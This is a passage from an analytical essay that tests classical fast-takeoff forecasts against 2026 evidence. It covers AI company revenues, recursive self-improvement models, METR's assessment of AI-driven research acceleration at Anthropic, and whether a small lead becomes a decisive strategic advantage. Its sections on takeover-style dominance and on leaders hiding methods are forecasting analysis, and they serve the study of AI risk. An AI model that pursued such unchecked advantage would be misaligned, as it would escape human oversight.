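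Neither estimate appears to include the AI answers on Google's own search page, so both probably understate Google's reach. *ChatGPT market share falls below 50% for first time* (Hale, 2026) reported an even lower share for ChatGPT in June. ChatGPT still has the largest audience, but its share of browser visits has fallen because rivals grew faster. Its own browser visits rose slightly between January and September. Xataka's *ChatGPT sigue siendo el rey, pero ya no es tan intocable* adds that ChatGPT's share had recovered a little from a low of 53.7 percent in April.

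### How Anthropic passed OpenAI in revenue

A *revenue run rate* is recent revenue, usually for a month, scaled up to a full year. OpenAI's was over $20 billion at the end of 2025. Anthropic's revenue for all of 2025 was $4.6 billion, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing opens the books*, but its quarterly revenue then grew very quickly.

| Quarter of 2026 | Anthropic's revenue | The same rate for a year |
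|---|---|---|
| January to March | $4.7 billion | $19 billion |
| April to June | $11.6 billion | $46 billion |
| July to September | $17.0 billion | $68 billion |

Anthropic probably passed OpenAI in revenue run rate in the spring of 2026. Fortune (2026) put Anthropic's run rate at $47 billion in May and judged that the company seemed to have moved ahead. Anthropic was still ahead in late November, with $81 billion to OpenAI's figure of about $70 billion, according to numbers Parekh cites.

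Anthropic's quarterly figures are fairly reliable because they come from its prospectus and the amended version it filed on November 2, before its stock market listing. The first-quarter figure is the half-year figure minus the second-quarter figure. OpenAI was still private, and its $70 billion figure comes from press reports. The two companies may also count sales through cloud partners differently. It is therefore less certain that the difference was $11 billion in November than that Anthropic overtook OpenAI earlier in the year.

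OpenAI and Anthropic have very different customers. Most people use ChatGPT for free, and OpenAI's $70 billion comes to $58 a year for each of its 1.2 billion weekly users, even with sales to businesses included. Nearly 12,000 organizations each spend at least $100,000 a year with Anthropic, and about 250 spend $10 million or more. They include more than half of the Fortune 500, according to Khaleej Times' *Anthropic's IPO filing shows explosive growth, risks and staggering costs* (2026).

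Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026) attributes Anthropic's lead largely to its early focus on business customers. Calling Anthropic the pioneer of that market would not be enough to show that first movers win. Golder and Tellis warned that if we define markets narrowly enough, every leader becomes the pioneer of its own niche and nothing can refute the theory. In AI tools for programmers, the niche that made Anthropic rich, GitHub Copilot went on general sale in 2022, three years before Claude Code.

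### Five ways an early lead could last

An early company could stay ahead through its brand, switching costs, user data, revenue or staff. Each of these could protect its market position without giving it a lead in capability.

| Mechanism | Consumers | Businesses | Capability lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brand and habit | Held | Weak | None visible |
| Switching costs | Weak | Partly held | None visible |
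| User data | No clear effect | Little data to use | None visible |
| Revenue that buys compute | Partly held | Held | Not over the closest rival |
| Attraction of staff | Indirect | Indirect | Mixed |

Brand and habit best explain ChatGPT's audience. People kept using it while Google or Anthropic had the top model on Epoch's index. But consumers can change their minds for reasons unrelated to a model's ability. Claude became the most downloaded app in Apple's US App Store after Anthropic refused to let the Pentagon use it for mass surveillance of Americans or fully autonomous weapons. Among businesses, Anthropic overtook OpenAI despite OpenAI's fame.

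Switching costs are low for most consumers, who can open another chatbot in seconds. Chatbots also lack the main protection that social networks have, since a chatbot doesn't become much more useful to someone when their friends use it. Businesses have more to lose by switching. PitchBook's *Anthropic* (2026) argues that customers have built Claude Code so deeply into their systems for testing and releasing software that they won't remove it just because a better model appears. It estimates that Claude Code has 54 percent of the enterprise coding market. It also puts the half-life of benchmark leads at six to 12 months and argues that switching costs don't fade in the same way.

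Anthropic's customer figures seem to support this, but they mainly show that customers wanted more AI, since most spending in a market growing this fast is new. The Indian Express' *What Anthropic’s IPO filing reveals about its soaring revenues* reports a net revenue retention rate of about 900 percent, which means that customers who together spent $100 a year earlier were now spending about $900, even counting those who cut back or left. A better test will come when customers' budgets stop growing and they have to choose between suppliers.

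There are already signs that businesses aren't locked in to a single AI provider. Mint reports that companies now use a variety of models and increasingly use cheap Chinese open-weight models for some tasks. Mowshowitz thinks Anthropic struggled relative to OpenAI in the third quarter partly because customers disliked several of its Opus models, while OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra was impressive. Anthropic's revenue still grew by 47 percent that quarter, so it was missing some of the market's growth rather than losing its customers.

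A developer with many users could improve its model by training on their conversations, which show what people want and where the model fails. By default, OpenAI trains on consumers' conversations but not on business customers' data, so the most valuable professional work contributes little to this training.

Graphite estimated that ChatGPT had 12 times as many sessions as Claude, yet OpenAI's and Anthropic's best public models were level. If user data gave a large and growing advantage, a 12-fold difference should have produced a visible lead, though OpenAI might have been behind without the data. Developers can also train on problems whose answers a computer can check, as DeepSeek did for its reasoning model, and these don't require users.

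Talented people want to join a company that is ahead, and shares that are rising quickly help to recruit them. But OpenAI's early success didn't keep the founders of Anthropic, Safe Superintelligence or Thinking Machines Lab from leaving to start rivals. Anthropic's listing may also lead staff to leave, because it will make many of them rich enough to do so. Employees other than the founders could sell up to 10 percent of their holdings on the first day, according to The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026).

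### From revenue to compute and back

A market lead could most plausibly become a capability lead through revenue. A company with more customers can buy more compute, use it to train a better model, and sell that model to more customers. This cycle could continue indefinitely, but only if each round brings in enough revenue to fund a larger one.

Suppose an extra dollar of compute eventually brings in r dollars of extra revenue, and the company spends a share s of that revenue on more compute. The first dollar then pays for

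r × s dollars of compute in the next round

If the product is above 1, each increase in spending is larger than the last. If it is below 1, the increases shrink and the company needs outside money to continue.

Anthropic's figures allow a rough estimate. In the first half of 2026 it had revenue of $16.3 billion, up from $1.16 billion a year earlier, and spent $8.95 billion on compute and infrastructure, up from $2.33 billion. Revenue therefore rose by about $2.30 for each extra dollar of compute. Compute spending equaled 55 percent of revenue, so

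2.3 × 0.55 ≈ 1.26

This almost certainly overstates what compute caused. Demand for AI was rising across the industry, and Anthropic would have gained from that even with a much smaller increase in compute. Much of its compute also served existing customers, which was necessary for the revenue but did not make the next model better.

Even a product of 1.26 would not create a growing lead if rivals had the same return. If a follower's product were 1.1, the leader's increases would be twice as large as the follower's after about five rounds. The loop therefore compounds into a lead only if the leader earns a return on its spending that rivals cannot match. Even then, the effect on capability could be small. Under the scaling law that Kaplan and colleagues measured, doubling the compute lowers a model's loss by only 3.4 percent. The leader would gain much more if it could use the extra compute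 to discover better methods and keep them private, or to run AI systems that did research.

Outside capital has done the most to offset a lead in revenue. Anthropic had raised $141 billion before its listing, and the listing brought in about $105 billion more for the company, counting a private sale of shares to cloud and chip companies. Together, that is over six times the roughly $38 billion its customers had paid it since the start of 2025. Funding on this scale can also keep a rival competing when its sales fall behind. OpenAI had compute commitments not far below Anthropic's, despite its lower revenue.

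Most of Anthropic's outside funding was still unspent at the end of September, however, so customers were covering much of its current spending. Customer revenue may not cover the next round of spending, because $69.8 billion of Anthropic's commitments falls due within 12 months, slightly more than a full year of revenue at the third-quarter rate.

Price competition reduces r. If Anthropic had to cut its prices by 40 percent without selling more, the $2.30 in the calculation would fall to about $1.40, and the product would fall from 1.26 to about 0.76. Each increase in compute would then pay for a smaller one. Lower prices would probably attract more use, so this example exaggerates the effect, but a company can't rely on a high return while an equally good rival is competing for its customers. According to Parekh, the top models from Anthropic and OpenAI already have the same list price.

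Cheap open-weight models also reduce the leader's revenue because many tasks don't need the best model. A bank may pay for Claude to rewrite its payment software and use a Chinese open-weight model to sort its email. The leader keeps the hardest work but has less money to fund its next model.

Dependence on suppliers further weakens the loop. Montgomery and Lieberman argued that pioneers could gain by controlling scarce assets, but the leader, Anthropic, buys much of its compute from Amazon and Google, which also resell Claude and develop competing models. At the listing price, each held a stake in Anthropic worth more than $100 billion. Part of Anthropic's spending therefore becomes revenue for its rivals, whose shareholders also gain when Anthropic's value rises.

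### Market position and capability position

OpenAI had by far the largest consumer audience in late 2026, Anthropic probably had the highest revenue, and the two companies' public models were level on the index. This suggests that being ahead in one of these areas did not reliably put a company ahead in the others.

The order of events is even harder to reconcile with a single lead across both market and capability. Anthropic probably passed OpenAI in revenue before it overtook OpenAI on Epoch's capabilities index in June 2026. OpenAI then partly recovered commercially.

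Market position matched capability more closely among businesses than among consumers. PitchBook cites independent tests in which Anthropic's Opus 4.8 was ahead at coding. Anthropic may therefore have won its revenue by being better at this one valuable kind of work, even though it was behind on average across many kinds. Among consumers, ChatGPT had 12 times as many sessions as Claude, and no comparable lead in ability explains that gap.

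The classical forecast was about capability, so a company with 1.2 billion users but no better models than its closest rival has nothing like Bostrom's decisive strategic advantage. A market lead would matter in that forecast mainly as a source of money for research, and so far that money has kept several companies near the frontier without giving either of the top two a clear lead. Mowshowitz reads Anthropic's core business plan as "closing the loop", or recursive self-improvement, and reports that the company expects to lose to its rivals if it fails to do this.

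## The premise of fast recursive self-improvement

A company whose AI repeatedly built better AI would be doing what Good described in 1965. The premise is also that this process would take AI from human level to far beyond it within weeks or perhaps months. This requires AI to do most of the research. A company can use AI every day and work faster because of it without meeting that condition.

People often conflate three claims about recursive self-improvement. The weakest is that AI measurably speeds up the work on its successor. A stronger claim is that this speedup sustains itself, so that each improvement brings the next one sooner even if nobody adds chips or staff. The strongest is that the whole process takes only weeks.

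AI can improve the training of its own successor without speeding up AI progress much. Transformer's *When AI starts writing itself* gives the example of AlphaEvolve, a coding agent that Google DeepMind announced in May 2025. The agent, which ran on Google's Gemini models, found a faster way to do one of the calculations used in training them. This shortened Gemini's training by about 1 percent, which hardly speeds up the search for the next improvement.

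### Recalcitrance and the number r

In Bostrom's equation, a system's rate of improvement equals the optimization power applied to it divided by its recalcitrance, or how hard it is to improve. Handing research over to AI raises the optimization power, which is the only effect Good's argument includes. But researchers usually find the easy improvements first, so recalcitrance may also rise. If a system becomes twice as good at research but the next improvement is three times as hard to find, progress slows to two-thirds of its earlier pace.

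In 2025 Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson, who study how AI might automate AI research, put Bostrom's question, how recalcitrance changes as a system improves, in a form that historical data could in principle answer. They asked how many times software efficiency doubles each time cumulative research effort doubles, and called that number r. (Software is twice as efficient if it reaches the same performance with half the compute.) In suitable units,

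S = E^r

where S is software efficiency and E is all the research effort so far.

Now suppose that AI does all the research on a fixed stock of chips. When software efficiency doubles, the same chips can run twice as many AI researchers, so twice as much research gets done each month. But doubling the efficiency again requires total effort to grow by a factor of 2^(1/r), so each doubling takes 2^(1/r) times as much new effort as the one before. Dividing the effort needed by the effort available gives

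time for the next doubling / time for the last one = 2^(1/r) / 2 = 2^(1/r − 1)

If r is above 1, progress accelerates without new hardware. If r is below 1, progress slows even though AI is doing all the work. Each doubling takes 0.89 times as long as the last when r is 1.2, and 1.35 times as long when r is 0.7.

This ratio is also the answer to Bostrom's question. If we measure a system's intelligence, I, by its software efficiency, recalcitrance changes by a factor of 2^(1/r − 1) with each doubling. On Bostrom's steepest curve, recalcitrance is proportional to 1/I, so each doubling takes half as long as the one before. No finite value of r produces a ratio as low as 1/2.

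The claim that r is above 1 is therefore much weaker than the claim that a takeoff would take weeks. The table shows how long ten doublings of efficiency, about a thousandfold gain, would take if the first took three months.

| r | Each doubling, compared with the last | Time for ten doublings |
|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 1.35 times as long | about 13 years |
| 1 | equally long | 2.5 years |
| 1.2 | 0.89 times as long | about 19 months |
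| 3 | 0.63 times as long | about 8 months |

Three months is slightly less than the doubling time implied by Ho's guess that software becomes ten times as efficient each year. For takeoff to take only weeks, full automation would also have to make research much faster at the outset. If automation made research ten times as fast, the first doubling would take about nine days, and at r = 1.2 all ten doublings would take about eight weeks.

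Even that is too simple, because r may change and would presumably fall as software approached its limits. The equation also leaves out training time. A developer that needs two months to train each new model can't go through ten generations in eight weeks, although it could train smaller models or improve an existing one in stages.

### Estimates of r and the shortage of compute

Measuring r requires historical data on software efficiency and research effort, and researchers don't have good data on either. In 2024, Epoch AI researchers estimated r for several kinds of software and found values both above and below 1. For AI software, Davidson used a central guess of 1.2 in a 2025 model, with a range from 0.4 to 3.6. His central guess implies that progress would accelerate, but the range includes values at which it would slow markedly.

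The historical record may also overstate r, because companies were buying more chips throughout. Gundlach and colleagues found that the transformer's advantage over older networks grew with the size of the training run, so some of the measured gain in software depended on larger training runs. That part of the gain would disappear if the number of chips stopped growing. If it accounted for a third of the doublings in efficiency, an estimate of 1.2 would fall to 0.8.

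A related dispute is about experiments, because AI researchers need chips to test their ideas. Transformer reports Davidson's view that the people behind the biggest innovations may number only in the "double digits", so running thousands or millions of AI systems at their level would enormously increase research labor. But those systems would all have to share the same chips to run experiments.

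Economists model this with a formula that combines compute for experiments, C, and research labor, L:

research input = (½ × C^ρ + ½ × L^ρ)^(1/ρ)

Here ρ measures how easily labor can replace compute. If C is fixed at 1 and L grows without limit, research input can at most double when ρ is −1 and can grow at most 32-fold when ρ is −0.2. When ρ is positive, there is no ceiling. Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu tried to estimate how replaceable compute is from data on four AI companies in 2025. They found that labor could easily replace compute in one version of their model, but not in the other, which assumed that useful experiments have to grow along with the largest training runs.

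Each side has a reasonable argument. Better researchers choose better experiments, catch errors before they waste a run, and learn more from small models. But some ideas, like the transformer, show most of their value only in large runs.

Compute also limits how much a speed-up in coding can accelerate AI progress today. Before METR's study of Anthropic, *My picture of the present in AI* estimated that AI made engineering at a leading company 1.6 times as fast but overall AI progress only 1.15 to 1.2 times as fast. The second figure is smaller because engineering is only part of the labor, labor is only one input to better algorithms, and better algorithms account for perhaps 60 to 80 percent of progress. The rest comes from larger training runs and more data.

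### How much of the research AI does

Anthropic has published an estimate that Claude led 26 percent of its AI research and development in August 2026. According to Luisa Rodriguez of the 80,000 Hours podcast, this means Claude did that share of the work from beginning to end, with people still supervising, up from almost none early in the year.

That is a steep rise, but it falls well short of most of the research. It would also produce only a moderate speed-up by itself. If 26 percent of the work took no time at all and the rest took as long as before, the whole would go

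1 / (1 − 0.26) ≈ 1.35 times as fast

Doubling the speed in this way would require AI to take over half the work, and a tenfold speed-up would require 90 percent.

The remaining work may be the hardest to hand over to AI. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes Claude as able to match or outperform skilled people at carrying out a well-specified experiment, but as having large gaps when it has to choose the goals. If choosing what to work on now takes up 5 percent of a project's time, the project can become at most 20 times as fast while people still do that part. But being able to test many ideas easily can partly make up for weaker judgment. Rodriguez quotes an Anthropic researcher who credits some promising directions to people being able to "spam 10 ideas at Claude and just see what sticks".

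Most of Claude's help at Anthropic still comes from people using it as an assistant, which the 26 percent figure doesn't include. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that in informal Slack polls, users of the best internal model said they were about 12 times as productive as without AI. A few months earlier, they had reported about half that for Mythos 5. According to Infobae, METR called these answers very weak evidence, because staff put little effort into them and a faster individual doesn't mean a faster company. If every engineer writes code four times as fast but the chips for testing it are already busy, the company finishes only a little sooner.

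Anthropic reported that its contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021 to 2024. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher writing in his own name, put that figure into several standard economic models, all of which implied that coding agents alone had more than doubled a researcher's effective output. This result assumes that each line of code is as good and as concise as before. Others at METR disagreed with his modeling.

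Pachocki attributed a smaller share of OpenAI's 2026 gains to automation. He was speaking only about pretraining, so his statement doesn't contradict Anthropic's figures, but it is a reason not to assume that every leading company had sped up as much.

### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

The best evidence about a whole company comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR's staff spent eleven weeks at the company, where they interviewed about 15 employees and saw benchmark scores for unreleased models, training compute, headcount, past gains in algorithmic efficiency and spending on AI agents. METR thought a marked acceleration would be surprising, because improvements get harder to find and progress had depended on ever more compute.

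METR's main public measurement uses AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. From March 2024 to October 2025, the scores of Anthropic's models rose at a fairly steady rate. Since then they have risen 1.9 times as fast, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8. Based on all the evidence it had seen, METR judged that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as before on well-specified tasks, though it would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3.

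METR then looked for the cause and was confident that training compute had not started to grow faster. Rodriguez reports that hiring, new data or a research breakthrough might have started the acceleration but could not explain why it lasted. METR's rough guess was that AI accounted for about 80 percent of the acceleration by October 2026, though it thought other causes had probably played a large role in late 2025. The timing gives the guess some support, because the scores began to rise faster at about the time Claude became able to write code for hours on its own.

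METR also concluded that AI could not yet make highly significant, fully autonomous contributions to the most important stages of model training, according to CNA's *Anthropic's models improving nearly twice as fast with help from AI*. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that researchers at Anthropic told METR of "signs of life" in this area.

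These figures allow a rough check on whether Anthropic had reached Bostrom's crossover, after which AI drives most of its own improvement. If the old pace was 1, the new pace is 2, and AI accounts for 80 percent of the increase, then AI contributes 0.8 out of 2, or 40 percent of current progress, which is less than half. Using values from METR's range changes the answer.

| Pace, compared with before | AI's part, at 80% of the increase | Share of current progress |
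|---|---|---|
| 1.3 | 0.24 | 18% |
| 2 | 0.8 | 40% |
| 3 | 1.6 | 53% |

By this measure, Anthropic was probably short of the crossover but may not have been far from it. The measure overstates AI's contribution, though, because it shows only roughly how much progress would stop if Anthropic's researchers lost access to Claude. Nearly all progress would stop if Claude had to work without the researchers, since it could not make the most important contributions alone.

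### Objections to METR's estimate

The estimate depends on which models and tests go into it. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, notes that it ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 across different analyses of the benchmarks, although Rodriguez reports that almost every version came out near two. When METR included other developers' models, the figure fell to 1.4. Anthropic may have been catching up after a slow start, which would make its recent pace look more impressive than it was. Or its models may have been less tuned to benchmarks than its rivals' were, in which case the comparison would understate its progress.

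The philosopher Toby Ord also reached 1.4, but by a different argument. In Rodriguez's summary, he thinks Claude Mythos came from a much larger training run, and that such runs bring a one-time jump. This can be true even if METR is right about compute. A company whose compute grows steadily may still devote much of it to one very large run, and if that run falls near the end of the record, the last part of the line looks steeper.

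The Mythos jump had puzzled people for months. Todd, in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, considered that it might be a fluke, or the result of an unusually large training run or help from AI. Mythos cost about five times as much to use as earlier models, which suggested to him that it was about five times as large. Anthropic had ruled out AI help as a major cause, saying that the people responsible for the advances made them "without significant aid" from the models of the time (quoted in Forecasting AI Futures' *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two*). So at least one of the jumps that make the trend line steep was mostly human work.

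The later internal models are the best evidence against Ord's view. If Mythos had been a single jump, progress should have returned to its old pace afterwards. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz (writing as thezvi) grants that the public models alone fit that explanation, but the three newer internal models continued along the steeper line. Adding new internal models also raised the estimate from 1.7, in Anthropic's system card for Claude Haiku 5.5, to METR's 1.9. However, three models trained within a few months of one another are weak evidence of a trend.

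Buck Shlegeris, an AI safety researcher, made another reply to Ord. He said the test scores were not METR's main reason for its conclusion, just the part Anthropic had not redacted. According to Rodriguez, the redacted evidence made METR take the doubling more seriously. Outsiders can't check this, and METR admitted that much of the redacted material had several plausible interpretations and that its own staff disagreed about it. Karthik Tadepalli, an economist, tried to check part of the result with public data. He expected to cast doubt on it but came away convinced.

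METR had some ties to Anthropic, the company it was assessing. It took no payment but got free use of Anthropic's models. One team member had declined a job offer from Anthropic, and a colleague without that conflict reviewed the member's work. METR also depends on companies' goodwill for future access. Anthropic had reasons to favor either answer, since rapid progress impresses investors but also obliges the company to take expensive precautions.

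Those obligations had been at issue since the summer. Anthropic planned much stronger security and monitoring if it passed its own threshold of two years of progress in one. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares the public and private versions of Anthropic's August risk report. The public version stated that AI was speeding up research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". The private version gave a central estimate just below two and added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated a speedup of 1.97 from one of the private indicators.

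METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that catastrophic risk from the July models was low but said they might already have crossed the threshold. In September, Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 5.5 still claimed only a speed-up of at least 1.5. After METR published, Anthropic stated in its stock market filing that it had now crossed the threshold, based on its current pace and what it expected from its next models. McCandlish had not gone that far when he responded on the day METR published. ETV Bharat quotes him as agreeing with many of METR's conclusions but saying it was hard to say exactly how much AI was speeding up the research. He promised a later report on where Anthropic stood against its own safety policy.

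All of these figures concern tasks that are easy to grade, and nobody knows whether progress on messier work has accelerated as much. But the index can also miss progress. METR pointed out that improvement in mathematics scores had not accelerated much, even while models were solving problems that mathematicians had failed to solve for decades.

Anthropic's progress probably sped up, with AI as one of the main causes. The evidence that the pace doubled is weaker, and the evidence that AI caused 80 percent of the increase is weaker still, because the reasoning behind that number is mostly hidden.

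### Whether the loop sustains itself

A doubled pace doesn't show that r is above 1, because progress speeds up while AI is taking over a growing share of the research, even if each improvement is much harder to find than the last. If AI does its share of the work instantly, the speed doubles when that share rises from zero to half, again at three-quarters, and again at seven-eighths. These three doublings have nothing to do with r. Whether progress keeps accelerating or slows down depends on r only once AI has little left to take over.

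The test also assumes fixed hardware, but Anthropic was buying chips as fast as it could. METR ruled out faster growth in training compute as the cause of the acceleration, but compute kept growing at its usual rate, and that growth still accounts for part of the current pace. If it stopped, progress would slow by an unknown amount.

An outsider estimating r at Anthropic would need to know how much its software efficiency has improved for a given amount of research effort. METR had data on algorithmic efficiency and headcount, but Bot Mutiny lists the estimates of algorithmic progress and the details of bottlenecks among the things METR saw and could not publish. So the public lacks the numbers that bear most directly on whether the loop sustains itself.

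METR's published findings slightly favor further acceleration. It saw no sign that a shortage of ideas, data, training compute or compute for experiments would prevent further progress in the next 12 months, and noted that some growth rates had recently risen again. If the limit on experiments were as severe as the pessimistic version of the formula implies, some strain should be visible by now. However, METR changed its view of the bottlenecks several times as it learned more, and said it was not confident in its final view.

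The claim that the self-improvement loop sustains itself is more plausible than it was before METR's study, but nobody has tested it. It would be informative if progress sped up further at a company that had already automated nearly all its research and was adding little hardware. No company has been in that position.

### From a doubled pace to a takeoff in weeks

A takeoff in weeks would require far faster progress than anything METR measured. To fit ten years of progress at the pace before October 2025 into four weeks, a company would have to go 130 times as fast. Transformer cites an estimate, from research based on interviews with AI researchers, that the pace could increase two- to 20-fold. At 20 times the old pace, four weeks would bring about a year and a half of progress. Davidson considers much larger gains possible, including a thousandfold increase in capabilities within a year,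 which would still be a moderate takeoff in Bostrom's terms.

Rodriguez describes a faster path in which, if the speed-up keeps climbing, two years of progress could take six months, then three months, then six weeks, halving each time. If equal steps on the index correspond to equal numbers of doublings in efficiency, no finite r could sustain this halving on fixed hardware. It could happen for a while as companies automated the rest of their research, but no one should extrapolate it indefinitely.

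Some well-informed people have nevertheless moved toward the fast view. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026. He said he had been seriously wrong and that METR's report made superintelligence within one to two years seem much more likely to him. Shlegeris put the chance that AI companies would build superintelligence within the next year at about one in three. Their surprise is good evidence that the loop became significant earlier than many specialists expected. Their forecasts also depend on how the loop behaves after full automation, and METR's report contains much less about that.

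Skeptics have had to revise their views as well. In 2025 Ege Erdil, a co-founder of the startup Mechanize, told Transformer that AI was "very far" from doing fairly simple software engineering by itself. That statement was out of date within months. He also thought that automating all of AI research would be vastly harder than automating simple programming, and nothing has yet refuted that view.

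The acceleration has been gradual and public, which counts against Yudkowsky's original picture of a brain in a basement. AI began to help with the research while it was still much worse than people at important parts of it. The help grew over at least a year, and outsiders measured it as it happened. In *Is Recursive Self-Improvement Safe?*, Conitzer (2026) says participants at an October workshop had to ask whether "recursive self-improvement" still applied if people did some of the steps and AI greatly sped up the whole process. He thought this already seemed to be happening.

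Other versions of the premise allowed for such a run-up. In a May review, METR (2026) had criticized Anthropic for overlooking the possibility that AI would greatly speed up research before it could do all of it. In *AI 2027*, a scenario that Kokotajlo and others published in 2025, AI speeds up research in stages. According to Rodriguez, the scenario does not reach the level METR found until early 2027. Events were therefore a few months ahead of a forecast that many people had considered extreme.

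The gradual start is little evidence for or against Bostrom's version, in which progress accelerates sharply only after the crossover. A company approaching the crossover would look much as Anthropic did in October 2026, but so would a company whose progress was about to level off because the remaining tasks were too hard to automate or r was below 1.

The premise as a whole is *partly triggered*. AI does a substantial part of the research at one leading company, people still direct it, and the company's progress has sped up. The claim that a loop exists has *held* for Anthropic, though the size of the effect is uncertain. Yudkowsky's picture of a sudden start without warning has *failed* for the systems that companies are building. The claims that the loop sustains itself and that it runs in weeks are *untriggered* because they apply only once AI does most of the work.

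## The premise that a small lead compounds into a decisive one

Faster research doesn't put a company further ahead if its rivals speed up just as much and a short delay puts them at no greater disadvantage than before. The last premise of the forecast is that a short delay would put rivals at a great disadvantage. It combines the claim that accelerating progress widens the gap in capability between leader and follower with the claim that a wide enough gap gives the leader power that nobody can check.

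Amadori, Behrens and colleagues (2025) describe this combination, without endorsing it, as the "dominance doctrine" in *The three main doctrines on the future of AI*. Its supporters expect any gap between developers to keep growing once AI does most AI research, so a developer who gets there with even a small lead can make it insurmountable. Amadori and colleagues quote Aschenbrenner, who thought it plausible that in a rapid intelligence explosion a lead of "mere months could be decisive".

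### Two projects three months apart

Suppose two projects follow the same path, with one always three months behind the other. If ability doubles every six months, the follower is half a doubling behind, so the leader is 2^(3/6), or about 1.41, times as able. That ratio stays the same as long as the doubling continues.

Now suppose that progress accelerates, and that the leader's ability after t months is

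L(t) = 1 / (1 − t/24)

The first doubling takes 12 months, the next takes six, and the one after that takes three. The follower's ability, F, is what the leader's was three months earlier, so

L(t) / F(t) = (27 − t) / (24 − t)

| Month | Steady doubling | Accelerating | Accelerating, with spillover |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.41 | 1.13 | 1.13 |
| 12 | 1.41 | 1.25 | 1.07 |
| 21 | 1.41 | 2 | 1.11 |
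| 23 | 1.41 | 4 | 1.27 |

In the third column, the leader goes from twice to four times the follower's ability in two months, even though the follower makes no mistakes and stays exactly three months behind.

The formula goes to infinity at month 24, so no real project could follow it to the end. If both projects stop improving at the level the leader reaches in month 23, the follower reaches that level in month 26. Over those three months, the leader's advantage falls from fourfold to threefold, then twofold, then nothing. A leader that wanted to make its advantage permanent would have to do so within those three months.

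This is also the steepest of Bostrom's curves, on which each doubling takes half as long as the last. The gap widens much more slowly when progress accelerates less sharply. Davidson's central guess for r, the number of doublings in software efficiency for each doubling of research effort, is 1.2. At that value, if the first doubling again took 12 months, the leader would take about seven years to become twice as able as the follower.

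### What spillover does to the gap

*Spillover* is the part of one developer's advance that also raises its rivals' ability. The last column of the table adds spillover to the accelerating case. Besides doing its own research, the follower closes a tenth of the remaining gap, measured in doublings, each month by reading papers, hiring people and training on the leader's outputs.

The gap shrinks at first because the leader is improving by only 4 percent a month. By month 14 the leader is improving by 10 percent a month, about as fast as spillover closes the gap, and from then on the gap grows. Even so, in month 23 the leader is only 1.27 times as able as the follower, instead of four times. The gap would stay small for longer only if spillover sped up along with the research.

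Some kinds of spillover could speed up. Training on a leader's outputs takes mostly chips and software, and a follower could use its own AI to work out how the leader's product was built. Other kinds depend on how often people change jobs or leak documents, which AI might not affect much. A leader can reduce spillover by keeping its best models internal or by withholding information about its methods, as Anthropic did when it redacted METR's report.

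### Kokotajlo's argument and his correction

In his 2019 essay for AI Impacts, Kokotajlo argued that one project could gain a decisive advantage even if takeoff were slow. He started from Christiano's view that the future would be like the Industrial Revolution but 10 to 100 times as fast. He also claimed that several times in the past 300 years, the strongest country could have conquered the whole world as it was 30 years earlier. For example, he thought the Germany of 1939 would have been a heavy favorite against everyone in 1910. If events moved 10 times as fast, a three-year lead would be worth as much as those 30 years, and at 100 times as fast, a lead of about four months would be enough.

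Leads of that length are fairly common in technology, and Kokotajlo thought an AI project could keep one by using every idea that others published while hiding its own. The rest of the world would discover more in total, but no single rival would have as many ideas to work with, so the leader would pull further ahead of the second-best project. He expected leaks to stay about as frequent as they are now, and pointed out that the Soviet Union had spies in the Manhattan Project but still took four more years to build a bomb. He thought there was at least a 30 percent chance that a slow takeoff would give one project the means to dominate.

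Kokotajlo withdrew the argument in *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA* (2021). He wrote that he had confused a lead measured in hoarded ideas with a lead measured in time. If a project has 100 ideas its rival lacks, and the rival gains 100 ideas a year, the lead is one year. Now suppose research speeds up tenfold, so that each year both projects get 900 ideas from public sources, while the leader finds 100 of its own and the rival finds 90. After a year the leader is 110 ideas ahead, but the rival now gains 990 ideas a year and needs only about six weeks to reach the leader's current position.

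He compared the projects to two identical cars accelerating up the same ramp, one three seconds after the other. The distance between them grows, but they remain three seconds apart. He likened public ideas to a strong wind pushing both cars, which increases the distance slightly but greatly reduces the time between them. He concluded that keeping a three-year lead throughout a slow takeoff would be almost as hard as turning a three-year lead into a 30-year lead during the twentieth century.

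The correction weakens the claim that a long lead survives takeoff more than it weakens the claim that a short lead in time can become a larger lead in capability. In the table, the follower is never more than three months behind, yet the leader's capability advantage grows. Someone asked Kokotajlo whether the power to dominate should depend on the lead in ideas rather than in time. He answered "Maybe" and said it would be good to have data on whether the lead needed for dominance had shortened as the pace of invention rose.

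He still thought that a lead of a few months to three years would probably be enough in a slow takeoff, if a project could keep it. He added that doing 30 percent of the strategically relevant research at the start of a takeoff lasting several years would probably be enough for a single company too.

### A model with transfer between laboratories

Burtsev (2026), in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, combines self-improvement and spillover in one model. For a single laboratory, he defines a number much like the reproduction number of an infection:

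R = χa / σ

*a* is how strongly a small gain in AI's research ability raises the productivity of later research, *χ* is the share of that effect that survives testing, training and deployment, and *σ* is how quickly further progress gets harder. A small gain leads to larger gains in later development cycles if *R* is above 1, and its effect fades if *R* is below 1.

In Burtsev's model, doing more research can't make a gain grow by more than a factor of R per development cycle. A small lead over an otherwise identical rival behaves like such a gain, so it has the same limit. If R is 1.5 and a cycle takes six months, a lead needs at least 20 months to quadruple.

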